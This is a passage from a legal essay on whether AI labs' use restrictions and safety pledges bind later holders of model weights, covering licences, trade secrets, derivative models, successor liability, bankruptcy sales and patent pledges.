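The BigScience licence, written in 2022 for a large open language model called BLOOM, requires anyone who distributes the model or a modified version to include the use restrictions in an enforceable agreement with the recipient. The restrictions therefore pass through a series of contracts. If D leaves them out of its contract with E, Lab A may be able to sue only D. Even if D includes them, D may be the only party entitled to enforce them against E. A careful lawyer would require every sublicence to name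 Lab A, and ideally T, as a third party with its own right to sue.

Restrictions can also affect what people build. The Allen Institute for AI first released Dolma, a large collection of training text, under a licence with use restrictions. It later switched to a more permissive licence, which let it release its OLMo models, trained on Dolma, under an ordinary open-source licence. This shows that developers pay attention to the terms attached to the materials they build on, and that whoever wrote a restriction can remove it when it becomes inconvenient.

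BigScience's licence is one of the responsible-AI licences (RAIL), which let people copy and adapt a model but forbid listed uses through behavioural-use clauses. Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma models carry similar terms. Both are open-weight models, so anyone can download the weights, but the licence may still limit what people do with them.

McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, measured how common these clauses are. Of the 1.7 million models they examined on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, almost 650,000 had a licence. Licences with behavioural-use clauses accounted for 12.1%, and ordinary open-source licences such as MIT and Apache for 61.5%. Those percentages must refer to the licensed models, since 61.5% of all the models would be more than a million. About 79,000 models therefore had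 behavioural-use clauses.

The researchers describe adoption as growing, but their earlier study had put the share of restricted models at over 20% after rapid growth from mid-2022. The number of restricted models may have risen while their share fell, or the two studies may have counted differently. A count of models is also a poor measure of importance, because it gives an obscure experiment the same weight as Llama.

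McDuff and colleagues also ran a website that generates customised licences. Between March 2024 and May 2025, people used it to create 308 licences, excluding obvious tests. Every licence contained ten compulsory clauses, including a ban on use for weapons or warfare, and users could add any of 15 others. The most popular addition was a ban on intentionally deceiving people, which appeared in 25% of licences. A more specific clause on military weapons and nuclear proliferation appeared in 17%. These choices show some demand for tailored terms, but generating a licence doesn't prove that anyone attached it to a model or that the model's users obeyed it.

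None of the 25 clauses would carry out Lab A's pledges, because they cover what people do with a model, such as harassing someone or writing malware. They don't require a holder to test a modified model for dangerous abilities before release, or to keep it private if it exceeds a danger threshold. Lab A would have to write those terms itself. Some developers have gone a little further, such as Meta, whose policy for Llama 3.2 forbids users to remove its safety measures. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, warn that such a ban may also discourage honest safety research.

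Finding violations is harder than writing clauses. McDuff and colleagues call the tools for tracking adherence "severely lacking". Software can scan a project for licensed code, but it usually can't tell whether somebody is using it for a forbidden purpose. Digital fingerprints and watermarks might help trace a model or its output. Even then, a small lab would need someone to receive complaints, investigate them and decide whether to sue.

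### What a model licence has to offer

Henderson and Lemley raise a more basic problem, which is that copyright may not protect model weights. A software licence is powerful because copying the software without permission would infringe copyright. The owner gives permission on certain conditions, and someone who breaks them may be an infringer even if they never signed anything. If nobody owns a copyright in the weights, people don't need permission to copy them, and copyright can't be used to enforce the licence's conditions.

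American copyright protects works by human authors. Engineers choose the training data and methods, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers in the weights. Henderson and Lemley compare the engineers' role to giving instructions to an artist, which the US Copyright Office does not regard as authorship of the picture. The weights are also functional, and copyright does not cover a method or process. A compiled program is as unreadable as a file of weights, but it is translated from code that a person wrote.

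They consider several ways a developer might rescue the claim. It could say that the weights are a compilation of its training data, but most labs don't own that data, and gathering whatever is available online may involve too little creativity to earn protection. It could rely on the software that runs the model, which probably is protected, but users can easily run the same weights with other software. Relying on the outputs wouldn't help either, since a machine produced them and most developers disclaim ownership of them.

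No court seems to have decided whether weights are protected, so this is a prediction about American law, though a well-supported one. In *Shadow Derivatives*, McCabe (2026) reaches the same conclusion about weights and the changes that further training makes to them. Henderson and Lemley cite scholars who have similar doubts about protection under Canadian and EU law.

Without copyright, Lab A still has a contract with D. Courts generally enforce terms that a user accepts by clicking a button, and a signed licence is stronger still. But federal copyright law sometimes overrides (preempts) a state-law claim that amounts to a copyright claim. Courts disagree about when this happens. In 1996, one federal appeals court held that a contract is different from copyright because the parties agreed to it, and many other courts have followed that reasoning. In 2022, another appeals court rejected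 a contract claim by Genius, a website that transcribes song lyrics, which had accused Google of copying its transcriptions. Genius did not own the lyrics, and its terms tried to control copying, which copyright law already governs.

Henderson and Lemley expect bans on building a competing model to fare worst. Limits on harmful use have better prospects because they concern safety, privacy or fraud more than copying. Lab A's release pledge falls somewhere between these categories, so its wording might matter. "Do not publish this model" sounds like a restriction on copying, while "do not give the public a system that can help build a biological weapon" sounds like a safety rule.

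The kind of deal might also matter. When Judge William Alsup rejected the social network X's claims against a company that had copied public posts, he objected to mass terms that affected hundreds of millions of people and distinguished them from "an arm's length contract between two sophisticated parties". Lab A's licence to D would be such a contract.

Preemption may not even arise if the defendant never agreed to the licence. As Henderson and Lemley put it, "IP rights operate against the world, but contracts don't." People often upload copies of open models with the licence altered or missing. Someone who downloads such a copy has agreed to nothing, and if copyright doesn't protect the model, the original developer has little legal recourse against them. Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce responsible-use terms, despite clear evidence of misuse.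 They would rather see legislatures ban harmful uses directly than rely on companies to police them.

### Reaching someone who never agreed

Trade secret law is the strongest reply to this argument. Information qualifies as a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't have it and the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The unpublished weights of a leading model should meet that test easily.

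The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets Lab A sue the person who broke a confidence and some of those who received the secret afterwards. Suppose D's licence requires it to keep the weights confidential and forbids it to pass them on, but D gives them to E. Even without a contract with Lab A, E is liable if it uses the weights while it knows, or has reason to know, that they came through someone who owed Lab A a duty to keep them secret or limit their use. "Reason to know" is close to inquiry notice, so E cannot protect itself by failing to ask why D is offering a valuable model at such a low price.

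Trade secret law also favours Lab A on timing. E's liability depends on what it knew when it used the weights, so a warning letter from Lab A may make E liable for what it does next. By contrast, a good-faith purchaser of land who learns of an unrecorded promise after the sale can usually ignore it. A court can order E to stop using the weights, although in exceptional cases it may let an innocent user continue in return for a royalty.

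This comes close to giving Lab A a servitude on its weights, but only while Lab A owns the secret and keeps it confidential. If B buys the weights outright, B normally owns the secret and can publish it. T cannot object under trade secret law, because T never owned the secret. Lab A could keep ownership and grant B a long licence instead, but B would presumably pay less. Publication ends the protection for everyone, so trade secret law does not protect open-weight models. Trade secret law also allows reverse engineering (studying a product to work out how it operates), so a rival that learns from a model's public answers may have a defence.

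Lab A could also sue for interference with contract. This claim can be brought against an outsider who knows about a contract and intentionally causes one party to break it, harming the other. If E knows that D's licence forbids a transfer and persuades D to make one anyway, Lab A may recover damages from E. Chafee noted in 1928 that this claim is close to a servitude on goods, and an English judge later explained *De Mattos* in similar terms.

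Interference has an advantage over trade secret law because T can use it as well. Suppose Lab A's deed with T says only that Lab A will not release the model. Selling the weights to B may not break that promise, in which case B has not caused a breach by buying them. If one more sentence in the deed forbids any sale unless the buyer signs the same promise, B causes a breach by knowingly arranging a sale without signing it. T then has a claim against B, even though B never dealt with T.

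The claim still has weaknesses. T must show that B knew of the contract and did more than passively accept an offer. It must also show that the breach harmed T, which is hard when the danger is to the public. D'Onfro points out that the likely remedy is damages, not an injunction. Copyright preemption may also defeat the claim, since courts have used it to dismiss some interference claims over AI training.

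### Fine-tuned, merged and distilled models

The next holder might modify the model or use it to make another one. Fine-tuning trains a model further, often to improve it at a particular task, and can also remove its safeguards. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them. Distillation trains another model on the original's answers, without using its weights.

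Copyright law treats adaptations, such as a film of a novel or a translation of a poem, as derivative works. McCabe argues that this category doesn't cover models derived from other models, because a derivative work has to contain some of the original's protected expression, and weights contain function, not expression. One model's influence on another is not enough. AI companies therefore define in their contracts which models count as derivatives, and McCabe calls these models "contractual derivatives".

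The BigScience licence has one of the broader definitions. It covers modified versions and any model made to perform similarly by transferring patterns from the original's weights or outputs, including through distillation. A developer who agreed to the licence would have trouble arguing that it didn't cover a distilled copy, but a third party who found that copy online with no licence attached could still argue that it never agreed to the terms.

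How well a restriction survives therefore depends on how the new model was made and on who holds it.

| New model | Claim against a maker who signed the licence | Claim against a later holder who signed nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned from private weights | Strong if the licence covers modified versions | Trade secret claim if the holder knew or should have known of the breach |
| Merged from private weights and another model | Good if the licence covers combinations, though the other model may have conflicting terms | Trade secret claim, but Lab A's contribution is harder to prove |
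| Distilled from a public service's answers | Uncertain, because copyright law may preempt the ban | Weak, because the answers are not secret |
| Any version of a published open-weight model | Possible in contract | Very weak |

McCabe wants courts to look harder at contracts that give a company exclusive control over learning that copyright doesn't restrict. He mainly worries that AI vendors will use such clauses to keep customers and shut out competitors. A safety clause has a better purpose, but it may use the same broad definition. A judge could also reasonably doubt the motives of a lab that invoked safety only against its rivals.

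Lab A could reduce that suspicion by narrowing its clause. If D fine-tunes the model into a small tool that translates restaurant menus, keeping a ban meant for biological weapons on that tool makes nobody safer. The clause could apply only to models that are made with Lab A's weights or answers and exceed the danger threshold. That would fit the purpose of the pledge better than covering every model derived from Lab A's. But somebody would have to measure each new model, and D would have a reason to choose an easy test, so the licence would need to name the test or an independent person to choose it.

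### Open release and negotiated licences

Once Lab A publishes its weights, it can no longer choose who receives them or take them back. Meta quickly lost control of its first Llama model in 2023, when copies appeared on unofficial sites. It sent copyright notices demanding their removal but, according to Henderson and Lemley, eventually gave up as the model spread and people began to contest the notices.

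Some developers have stopped attaching use restrictions to their models. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its V3 model with behavioural-use clauses but put its later R1 model under the MIT licence, which has none. Stability AI dropped the restrictions on its Stable Diffusion image model and then brought them back. McDuff and colleagues see such changes as a sign that developers are unsure about clauses that no court has tested.

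A negotiated licence gives Lab A much more control. It can investigate D before signing, require audits, forbid sublicensing and keep the weights secret. If it runs the model on its own computers and gives D access only over the internet, it can cut D off without going to court. How well a restriction works in practice often depends more on this kind of control over access than on its legal wording.

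Microsoft's licence from OpenAI is probably the best-known example. Under terms the companies announced in October 2025, Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. The rights extend to models created after OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence (broadly, AI that matches people across most valuable work), subject to "appropriate safety guardrails". That phrase makes safety part of the bargain between the companies, but the announcement did not define the guardrails or say who decides what is appropriate. It also did not say whether Microsoft must follow OpenAI's own framework, or what happens if OpenAI weakens it. The full contract may answer these questions, but outsiders cannot rely on terms they haven't seen.

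In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over limits on the use of Anthropic's Claude models. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation that threatened its business with defence contractors. Anthropic challenged the government's actions in court. OpenAI meanwhile reached its own agreement to supply the Pentagon.

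Anthropic could keep its limits because it controlled the model and was willing to lose the customer. Its refusal did not bind OpenAI or any other supplier. A member of the public could not have made Anthropic refuse, because the limits were terms between Anthropic and its customer, who could have agreed to remove them. The dispute was about politics and bargaining power at least as much as contract law.

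If B later buys all of Lab A's shares, it also gains control of Lab A's side of every licence. B can then have Lab A release D from the restrictions, decline to sue E, or offer the next customer a licence without them. Flow-down clauses can bind a long line of licensees to a promise, but they don't stop the original licensor from waiving it. To prevent that, Lab A would have to act before B makes an offer, by giving T its own right to enforce the safety terms and requiring T's consent to any waiver.

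## Making the buyer of the business answer: successor liability

A covenant or licence attached to Lab A's weights does not cover models that B trains itself. Successor liability could cover those models, because it makes whoever carries on a business liable for the obligations of the company that ran it before.

The argument for applying successor liability to safety pledges rests on fairness. Suppose Company B buys Lab A's weights, name, customer contracts and research team, and Lab A then dissolves. Customers may notice no change. B profits from a reputation for caution that Lab A earned partly by making its pledges, so it seems fair that B should keep them. But courts developed successor liability mainly to compensate injured people and pay creditors, and it rarely makes a buyer keep the seller's promises about future conduct.

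### The default rule and its four exceptions

The buyer in an ordinary asset sale does not take on the seller's liabilities. *Ray v. Alad Corp* (Wright 1977), an opinion for California's Supreme Court, defends this rule because it lets capital move freely. Creditors also lose little if the price is fair, since the seller can pay them from the cash it received for, say, its factory. A fair price does not protect a safety pledge in the same way. If Lab A sells a dangerous model to Lab B for a billion dollars, the money does not stop Lab B from releasing it.

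The first exception applies if the buyer agreed, expressly or by implication, to assume the liability. In *Ray*, the buyer of a ladder business agreed only to pay for materials the seller had ordered and to fill the seller's unfinished orders. B could likewise agree to keep Lab A's pledges. T, the charity in Lab A's deed, might argue that B assumed the pledges by implication if B merely told the press that Lab A's safety policy was still in place. But a general reassurance is weak evidence that B agreed to pay for outside testing every year.

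A sale may also be a merger in substance, which lawyers call a de facto merger. Wright describes two patterns. In a 1936 California case about a cab company, the buyer took all the assets and provided nothing that could pay the seller's creditors. In a 1974 case from Michigan, the buyer paid entirely in its own shares, which the seller promptly distributed to its shareholders as it liquidated, so they owned part of the combined business, as they would after a real merger. Lab A would fit the Michigan pattern if it took B's shares as payment, distributed them to its shareholders and dissolved. A cash sale at a fair price would fit neither pattern.

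The third exception covers a buyer that is a "mere continuation" of the seller. The California test is much narrower than that phrase seems to suggest, because keeping the seller's name, staff and products is not enough. Wright found that courts had required an inadequate payment to the seller's creditors, or at least one person who was an officer, director or shareholder of both companies. He cited *Stanford Hotel v. Schwind* (1919) among other cases. Later courts have usually required the inadequate payment. A federal appeals court had taken a broader view in *Cyr v. Offen* (1974), holding a buyer liable as a continuation even though it had paid a proper price at arm's length. The California court refused to change the general rule to follow *Cyr*. Licence-and-hire deals, such as Google's with Character.AI, are even further from meeting the California test, because the start-up receives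 payment and stays in existence.

Finally, a buyer is liable if the transfer was a fraudulent attempt to escape the seller's debts. The US Supreme Court applied a similar idea in *Southport Petroleum* (1942), accepting that a labour order could bind a new employer that was "merely a disguised continuance of the old employer". If Lab A's founders set up a new company, moved the weights into it and published the model, T would have a good case under this exception. T's case would be much weaker against an unrelated buyer that paid full price, even if Lab A was glad to be rid of the pledge.

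Where a court finds a de facto merger or a mere continuation, it treats B much as it would treat Lab A. T could then argue that B must keep Lab A's contractual promises about the future as well as pay its debts. But the deal most likely to separate a model from the pledges made about it is an ordinary cash purchase by an unrelated company, and that falls outside all four exceptions unless B agrees otherwise.

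### The ladder case and the product-line exception

In March 1969 Herbert Ray fell from a defective ladder in a laundry room at the University of California, Los Angeles. The company that made the ladder, Alad Corporation, no longer existed. It had sold its plant, inventory, name and goodwill for a little over $207,000 in July 1968 and dissolved within two months. The buyer kept the same factory workers, designs and sales representatives, took the name Alad Corporation, and gave customers no sign that anything had changed.

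None of the four exceptions applied, so the court created another one. A company that buys a manufacturing business and continues its product line is strictly liable (liable without proof of fault) for defects in the products the seller made in that line. The court gave three reasons. The purchase and dissolution had left Ray with almost no chance of compensation from the original company. The buyer had the designs and staff it needed to estimate the risk from old ladders, and could insure against it and spread the cost among new customers. And the buyer was benefiting from goodwill that the old company could not have enjoyed without also being liable for its ladders.

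The last of these reasons applies well to Lab A's case, since B would be enjoying goodwill that the pledges helped to create. The reason about insurance does not apply, because a manufacturer can estimate how many old ladders will fail and add the cost to the price of new ones, while a promise to withhold a model has no such cost to spread. More importantly, the decision made the new Alad pay for ladders already sold, but did not make it keep any promise the old company had made about how to build the next one.

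The product-line exception has also had little effect, even in California. Stanley (1998) reported that a California court had held a successor liable under it that year for only the second time in the state. A year later, Sills (1999), in *Monarch Bay II v. Professional Service Industries, Inc*, refused to extend it to negligence. A landslide had damaged an apartment complex, and the owner wanted compensation from the company that had bought the assets of one of the engineering firms that had certified the site. Florida's supreme court rejected the exception in 1982, as did New York's highest court in 2006. Someone harmed by a model that Lab A had already released might try to use the exception against B in a state that accepts it, but would first have to persuade the court to treat the model as a product.

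### When an employer sells the business

Courts have extended successor liability furthest to protect employees. Kenneth Baker delivered and sold soft drinks for Golden State Bottling in Sacramento until the company fired him in 1963 for union activity. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces American labour law, ordered Golden State and its successors to rehire him with back pay. Golden State still hadn't done so when it sold the business to All American Beverages, an unconnected company that kept the staff, supervisors and working methods. In *Golden State Bottling Co. v. NLRB* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld an order that All American give Baker his job back and share liability for his lost pay.

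The result depended on whether All American knew of Baker's case when it bought the business. All American denied knowing, and two Golden State officials testified that they had not mentioned the case. But one of them was the manager who had fired Baker. He had joined the sale negotiations at least once, and All American had made the purchase conditional on his staying. The NLRB's examiner did not believe the denials and found that All American had known, and the Court let that finding stand. A company that buys an AI lab and hires its safety team would find it just as hard to deny knowing about the lab's commitments.

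Lower courts extended this reasoning to job discrimination. *EEOC v. MacMillan Bloedel Containers* (1974) listed nine factors, but later courts have concentrated on three:

- whether the buyer had notice of the claim
- whether the seller can still give the victim relief
- whether the business has continued without substantial change

The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Successor Liability in Section 363 Sales* treats notice to the buyer as essential for federal employment claims. It contrasts them with product claims, which can come from accidents that happen after the sale, so nobody could have warned the buyer about them.

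Congress had told the NLRB to take whatever action would carry out the labour statute's policies, and the Court thought it would undermine those policies to let an employer defeat Baker's rights by selling the business. Employees have no say when owners negotiate a sale. If the new owner left Baker without a job, the remaining staff might reasonably conclude that union activity was still dangerous. The cost to the buyer was modest, because a buyer that knows about a claim can pay less for the business or make the seller promise to reimburse it.

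An ordinary contract dispute involves no comparable statute that could outweigh the default rule. Much of the Court's reasoning would still fit a safety pledge, because the public takes no part in the negotiations when B buys Lab A, and B can read the framework and adjust its price. But judges have no general power to further the policies of a framework that Lab A wrote for itself. A statute that made it unlawful to break a published framework could supply the missing public policy, and courts might then treat B as they treated All American.

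### Past wrongs and future conduct

Even the labour cases don't make a successor keep its predecessor's promises. In *NLRB v. Burns* (1972), one security company replaced another at a plant and hired most of its guards. The Supreme Court required the new company to bargain with the guards' union but refused to hold it to the old company's contract, because Congress had not wanted the law to force the terms of a labour agreement on anyone. The Court kept to that decision when it ruled for Baker a year later.

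All American had to reinstate Baker after the sale to remedy a wrong Golden State had committed before it. The Court noted that if Golden State had reinstated and paid him before the sale, All American would have owed him no more than it owed any other employee. The NLRB did not order All American to refrain from unfair practices of its own, because All American had not committed any.

A safety pledge is more like the labour contract in *Burns*. Suppose Lab A breaks its release pledge, a customer suffers losses, and B then buys the business. If the customer has a valid claim, it is a debt for past harm, which might pass to B under successor liability. But if Lab A keeps the pledge until the day of the sale, there is no such debt for B to take over. Most of the law on successors does not address whether B must then withhold the next model.

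### Mergers and orders that bind successors

Future duties do pass in a true merger. In *John Wiley & Sons v. Livingston* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a company could be required to arbitrate with a union under a labour contract signed by a business that had merged into it. The Court relied partly on the continuity of the workforce, which had moved across together. Lab A's deed with T should survive a merger even more easily, because no labour policy weighs against it.

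A court order can also bind a business's new owner. Rule 65(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits an injunction to the parties, their officers, agents, employees and lawyers, and people who act in concert with them and have actual notice of the order. Lawyers often add "successors and assigns" to an order, but the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Regal Knitwear v. NLRB* (1945) that these words do not widen its reach. Whether a successor has to obey depends on its actual relationship with the original party and on its conduct. In Baker's case, the Court found that relationship because All American had bought a continuing business knowing that the wrong was still unremedied. All American was also entitled to a hearing on whether it was a successor.

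If a court had issued an injunction against Lab A releasing a model without safeguards, and B bought the business knowing this and carried it on, B would therefore probably have to obey the injunction. If Lab A had only promised this in a blog post, B would not be bound. But T would have to get the injunction before the sale, and courts don't usually issue one against a company that is keeping its promise.

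Regulators can obtain similar orders by settlement. In 2011 Twitter settled a case brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) over its failure to secure users' data. A second order followed in May 2022, and Elon Musk bought the company that October. The duties last until 2042, according to EPIC, a privacy group that wants the FTC to keep them in force. In 2026 the renamed company, X Corp., asked the FTC to cancel the order or end it that year. According to the FTC's summary (2026), X Corp. argued that the order bound a company that "no longer exists", that everyone responsible for the failures had left, and that X had since built a strong privacy programme. X Corp. also complained in its petition that the order took engineers away from innovation at a group of companies central to American AI, including xAI. A letter released by Senator Markey's office (2026) replied that Musk "knew what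 he was buying" and that X is Twitter's successor.

X Corp. had to ask for the order to be ended because new owners, new managers and a new name had not ended it. A similar order against an AI lab could keep a testing duty in force through a sale, which the lab's own policy could not do. The weakness is that the regulator can release the company whenever its priorities change.

Such an order can also name later holders in advance. The California Attorney General's (2016) conditions on the sale of Gardens Regional Hospital covered successors, anyone who acquired substantially all the hospital's assets, and its future managers, licensees and operators. An agency could use nearly the same list for an AI model, though the conditions might not survive if the owner went bankrupt.

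### Sales "free and clear" in bankruptcy

A frontier lab could run out of money. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) estimates that a sudden liability of about $20 billion would bankrupt some AI start-ups and possibly OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) describes xAI as having billions of dollars in debt and little revenue before SpaceX took it over. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes nationalizing failed labs, but the usual outcome is a sale to the highest bidder.

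The law on selling a bankrupt company's model is almost untested. Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* identifies the June 2025 bankruptcy filing by Builder.ai's parent as the first prominent AI insolvency of the current cycle. That case largely concerned allegations of fraud and did little to settle how courts will treat model weights.

Section 363(f) of the US Bankruptcy Code lets a bankrupt company sell property "free and clear" of other people's interests in it. The seller must meet one of five conditions:

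- Other law allows a sale free of the interest.
- The holder of the interest consents.
- The interest is a lien (a creditor's security over the property), and the price exceeds the value of all the liens.
- There is a genuine dispute about the interest.
- A court could compel the holder to accept money instead.

Trans World Airlines (TWA) once put flight attendants on leave as soon as they became pregnant. In 1995 it settled their discrimination suits by giving some 2,000 of them travel vouchers, about 25 each, that were good for life. Most saved them for retirement. TWA went bankrupt in 2001, and American Airlines offered $742 million for nearly all its assets, free of liability for the vouchers and for 29 pending discrimination charges.

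Writing for a federal appeals court in *In re Trans World Airlines, Inc*, Fuentes (2003) upheld that sale. He read "interest" to include obligations that arise from the property, and reasoned that TWA would not have employed the attendants if it had not run an airline. He also held that they could be made to accept money instead of vouchers, because a voucher represents a seat, which has a price. If the attendants could pursue American as well, they would do better than creditors whom the Code ranks above them. American had made the only bid that met the court's rules, and without it some 20,000 people would probably have lost their jobs.

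The court turned TWA's promise about the future into a low-ranking claim for money. A promise to withhold a dangerous model is harder to price than an airline seat, and the land cases help T on this point. Holland & Hart's *Shedding Burdensome Restrictive Covenants in Real Estate Sales* starts from the rule that a bankruptcy sale leaves recorded covenants in place, because nobody can compel their holders to take money instead. In the standard example, the Seventh Circuit's *Gouveia v. Tazbir* (1994), the bankrupt owner of a plot in a neighbourhood restricted to single-storey houses could not sell it free of the restriction.

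Reeves's *A Section 363 Sale Does NOT Transfer Property Free and Clear* discusses a case closer to AI, *In re Hassen Imports*, in which a city had the right to approve anyone who ran a car dealership on certain land. According to DailyDAC, the court saw no way to satisfy that right except to let the city keep approving or refusing operators. A testing institute with a right to approve each new holder of Lab A's weights could make the same argument.

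The protection has gaps, though. In the *Daufuskie* case of 2010, described in Law Journal Newsletters (2019), a court allowed a sale free of a covenant because circumstances had changed or the covenant's validity was in genuine dispute. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Florida accepted in *In re TOUSA, Inc* (2008) that a covenant would generally block such a sale, but allowed this one because the restriction was unreasonable under Florida law. A servitude on model weights would be very vulnerable to these arguments. No court has recognised one, so B could easily show a genuine dispute about whether T's right exists.

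A bankruptcy sale can also remove conditions that a regulator has imposed. In 2015 California's attorney general approved a deal for a group of hospitals on condition that two of them provide acute and emergency care for ten years. The group, by then called Verity, went bankrupt in 2018, and Santa Clara County offered $235 million for those two hospitals. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Central District of California authorised a sale free of the 2015 conditions. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Judge rejects attorney general's attempt to block sale of 2 California hospitals*, the attorney general tried to stop the sale and failed.

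When Verity later sold to another buyer, Prime, the parties settled. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Central District of California approved terms that removed some of the attorney general's conditions, and it withdrew its earlier ruling. Prime accepted other duties, including $9.35 million a year of charity care. The settlement is a weak precedent because it was limited to one sale. Still, the two sales show that bankruptcy can remove a duty to keep providing a service, and that a determined regulator may recover part of that duty through negotiation.

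### Claimants who did not know about the sale

General Motors filed for bankruptcy on 1 June 2009. Within forty days it had sold its main business to a new company, mostly owned by the US Treasury, free and clear of nearly all the old company's liabilities. In 2014 the new company, New GM, began recalling cars with an ignition switch that could shut off the engine while the car was moving and disable the airbags. Many of the cars had been built before the bankruptcy. When their owners sued, New GM argued that the court order approving the sale protected it from their claims.

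The Second Circuit's *In re Motors Liquidation Co* (2016) first determined which claims the free-and-clear order covered. Such an order can remove a claim for payment that arises from the seller's ownership of the assets and from conduct before the bankruptcy, provided the seller had some contact with the claimant. The order therefore covered claims by people hurt before the sale and by owners whose cars had lost value. It did not cover claims by people who bought used cars after the sale, whom the old company could not have identified, or claims about New GM's own later conduct.

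The court then refused to enforce the order even against many of the owners it covered. The old company knew about the switch, or should have known, and federal law required it to keep the names and addresses of its cars' first owners. The Constitution therefore entitled those owners to a letter or something equivalent, but the company had only published general notices. New GM argued that a letter would have changed nothing, because the bankruptcy judge had rejected every similar objection. The appeals court answered that the terms were negotiable. State attorneys general had persuaded New GM to accept claims under "lemon laws", which protect buyers of faulty cars, without showing that the law required it, so owners with billions of dollars in claims might have won something too.

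The buyer's knowledge decided the Leicester Square case, but New GM lost its protection because the claimants did not know that the sale threatened their rights. In its request for Supreme Court review, General Motors (2017) asked whether a good-faith purchaser should lose what it paid for because the seller gave poor notice. The objection has some force, since a buyer can't always tell what a seller is hiding, but the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

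### Auctioning Lab A's weights

Suppose Lab A goes bankrupt. B offers to buy its weights, code and name but refuses to assume any safety pledge, and asks the court for an order transferring the assets free and clear.

Lab A's published framework does not bind B. Nobody had a right to enforce it even before the sale, so the order has nothing to remove. Bankruptcy law restricts sales of customers' personal data that would violate the seller's privacy policy, but it has no equivalent rule for safety policies.

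T has a deed, so Lab A must tell it about the sale directly, and T can object. T will argue that the deed creates a servitude on the weights and that money is no substitute for keeping the model private. B will answer that the servitude is genuinely disputed, and B would probably win. If the court treats the deed as an ordinary contract, Lab A can stop performing it. T then has a claim for damages alongside the other unsecured creditors, but the claim may be worth almost nothing because T has lost no money.

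If Lab A hid the sale from T, T can rely on *Motors Liquidation* and ask the court not to enforce the order against it. If that succeeds, T is only back where it would have been without the order, and must still prove that the deed binds a later owner or that one of the four exceptions applies. T may not be able to bring a claim under the "mere continuation" exception itself. *3rd Circ. Ruling Gives 363 Asset Purchasers More Security* (Powers, 2014) reports a decision that certain claims of this kind belong to the bankrupt company's estate, so individual claimants could not bring them.

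D, which has a licence to use the model, is in a much stronger position. Baker Donelson's lawyers think that weights protected as a trade secret probably count as intellectual property under the Bankruptcy Code. If so, D could choose to keep its licence and go on paying royalties, and the sale generally could not take that right away. Bankruptcy law may therefore protect a customer's right to use the model better than a charity's right to stop the model's release.

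B remains responsible for what it does after the sale. On copyright, Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset* says that if Lab A trained the model on works it had no right to use, the order may not protect B when it puts the model into its own product. B could also face claims if it advertised Lab A's safety record after removing the safeguards. The court in *Motors Liquidation* had in mind claims that New GM misdescribed the safety of the old company's cars. But such claims rest on duties that general law places on B, which B would owe even if Lab A had never pledged anything.

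T's best chance may be to do what the attorneys general did in the GM case and bargain before the judge approves the sale. It could ask B to assume the release pledge, or look for another bidder willing to do so. Lab A's creditors will resist any condition that lowers the price, and the judge needs only a good business reason to approve the sale they prefer. The creditors will also be in a hurry, because a frontier model loses much of its value within months. If the sale moves as fast as GM's did, T will have about forty days to hire lawyers, assess the model and find another bidder.

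## Public promises that survived a sale: patent pledges and privacy policies

T had a deed, but most people who care about Lab A's pledges have only the words on its website, and neither land law nor successor liability does much to protect them. In two other fields, though, regulators have often required buyers of patents or personal data to honour promises that the sellers made to the public. Manufacturers had designed products around patent owners' promises to license their inventions fairly, and consumers had handed over their data under privacy policies.

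The case for binding the buyer is that people acted on the promise before the sale and can't easily undo what they did. Suppose a hospital spends two years building its systems around Lab A's model because Lab A has promised outside testing before every release. If a buyer can acquire the model and drop the testing, it gains a customer that the promise attracted and that can't easily switch. American courts can enforce such a promise under promissory estoppel, even without a bargain, if the promisor should have expected someone to act on it and someone did. But promissory estoppel ordinarily binds only the promisor, so regulators needed another way to reach the buyer.

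### Why selling a patent threatened the promise

Phones and networks from different companies work together because they follow common technical standards. Industry bodies write these standards, among them the IEEE, an engineers' association responsible for Ethernet and Wi-Fi, and ETSI, which covers European telecoms. Following a standard often requires using a patented invention. While engineers are still choosing between technologies, a patent owner has little power over the price. But once manufacturers have designed their products around the invention, the owner can charge them for the cost of switching as well as for the invention itself.

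Standards bodies ask patent owners for a FRAND commitment, a promise to license the patent on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Kesan and Hayes point out in *Patent Transfers in the Information Age* that these bodies generally don't specify which terms qualify, so a FRAND commitment can be as vague as a safety pledge. But it is harder to take back. ETSI, for example, asks for an irrevocable undertaking, whereas an AI lab can usually rewrite its own safety framework.

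A buyer of the patent has made no such promise and may have less reason for restraint. A phone maker that overcharges for its patents risks retaliation, because it needs other companies' patents for its own phones, but a company that only collects royalties has no products that those companies could sue over.

The leading American example began in 1994, when National Semiconductor wanted the IEEE to use its technology in a faster version of Ethernet. National offered a licence to anyone for a flat $1,000, according to the National Research Council's *Transfers of Patents with Licensing Commitments* (2013). The patents later passed through several owners to Negotiated Data Solutions (N-Data), which demanded much more. N-Data's staff included former National employees, who presumably knew about the original offer.

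In 2008 the FTC voted three to two to treat N-Data's demands as an unfair method of competition, even though the 1994 promise was National's and not N-Data's. N-Data settled, and the FTC's order held it to National's original terms. The majority feared that standards bodies could no longer trust a respected company's assurances if a later owner of its patents might ignore those assurances.

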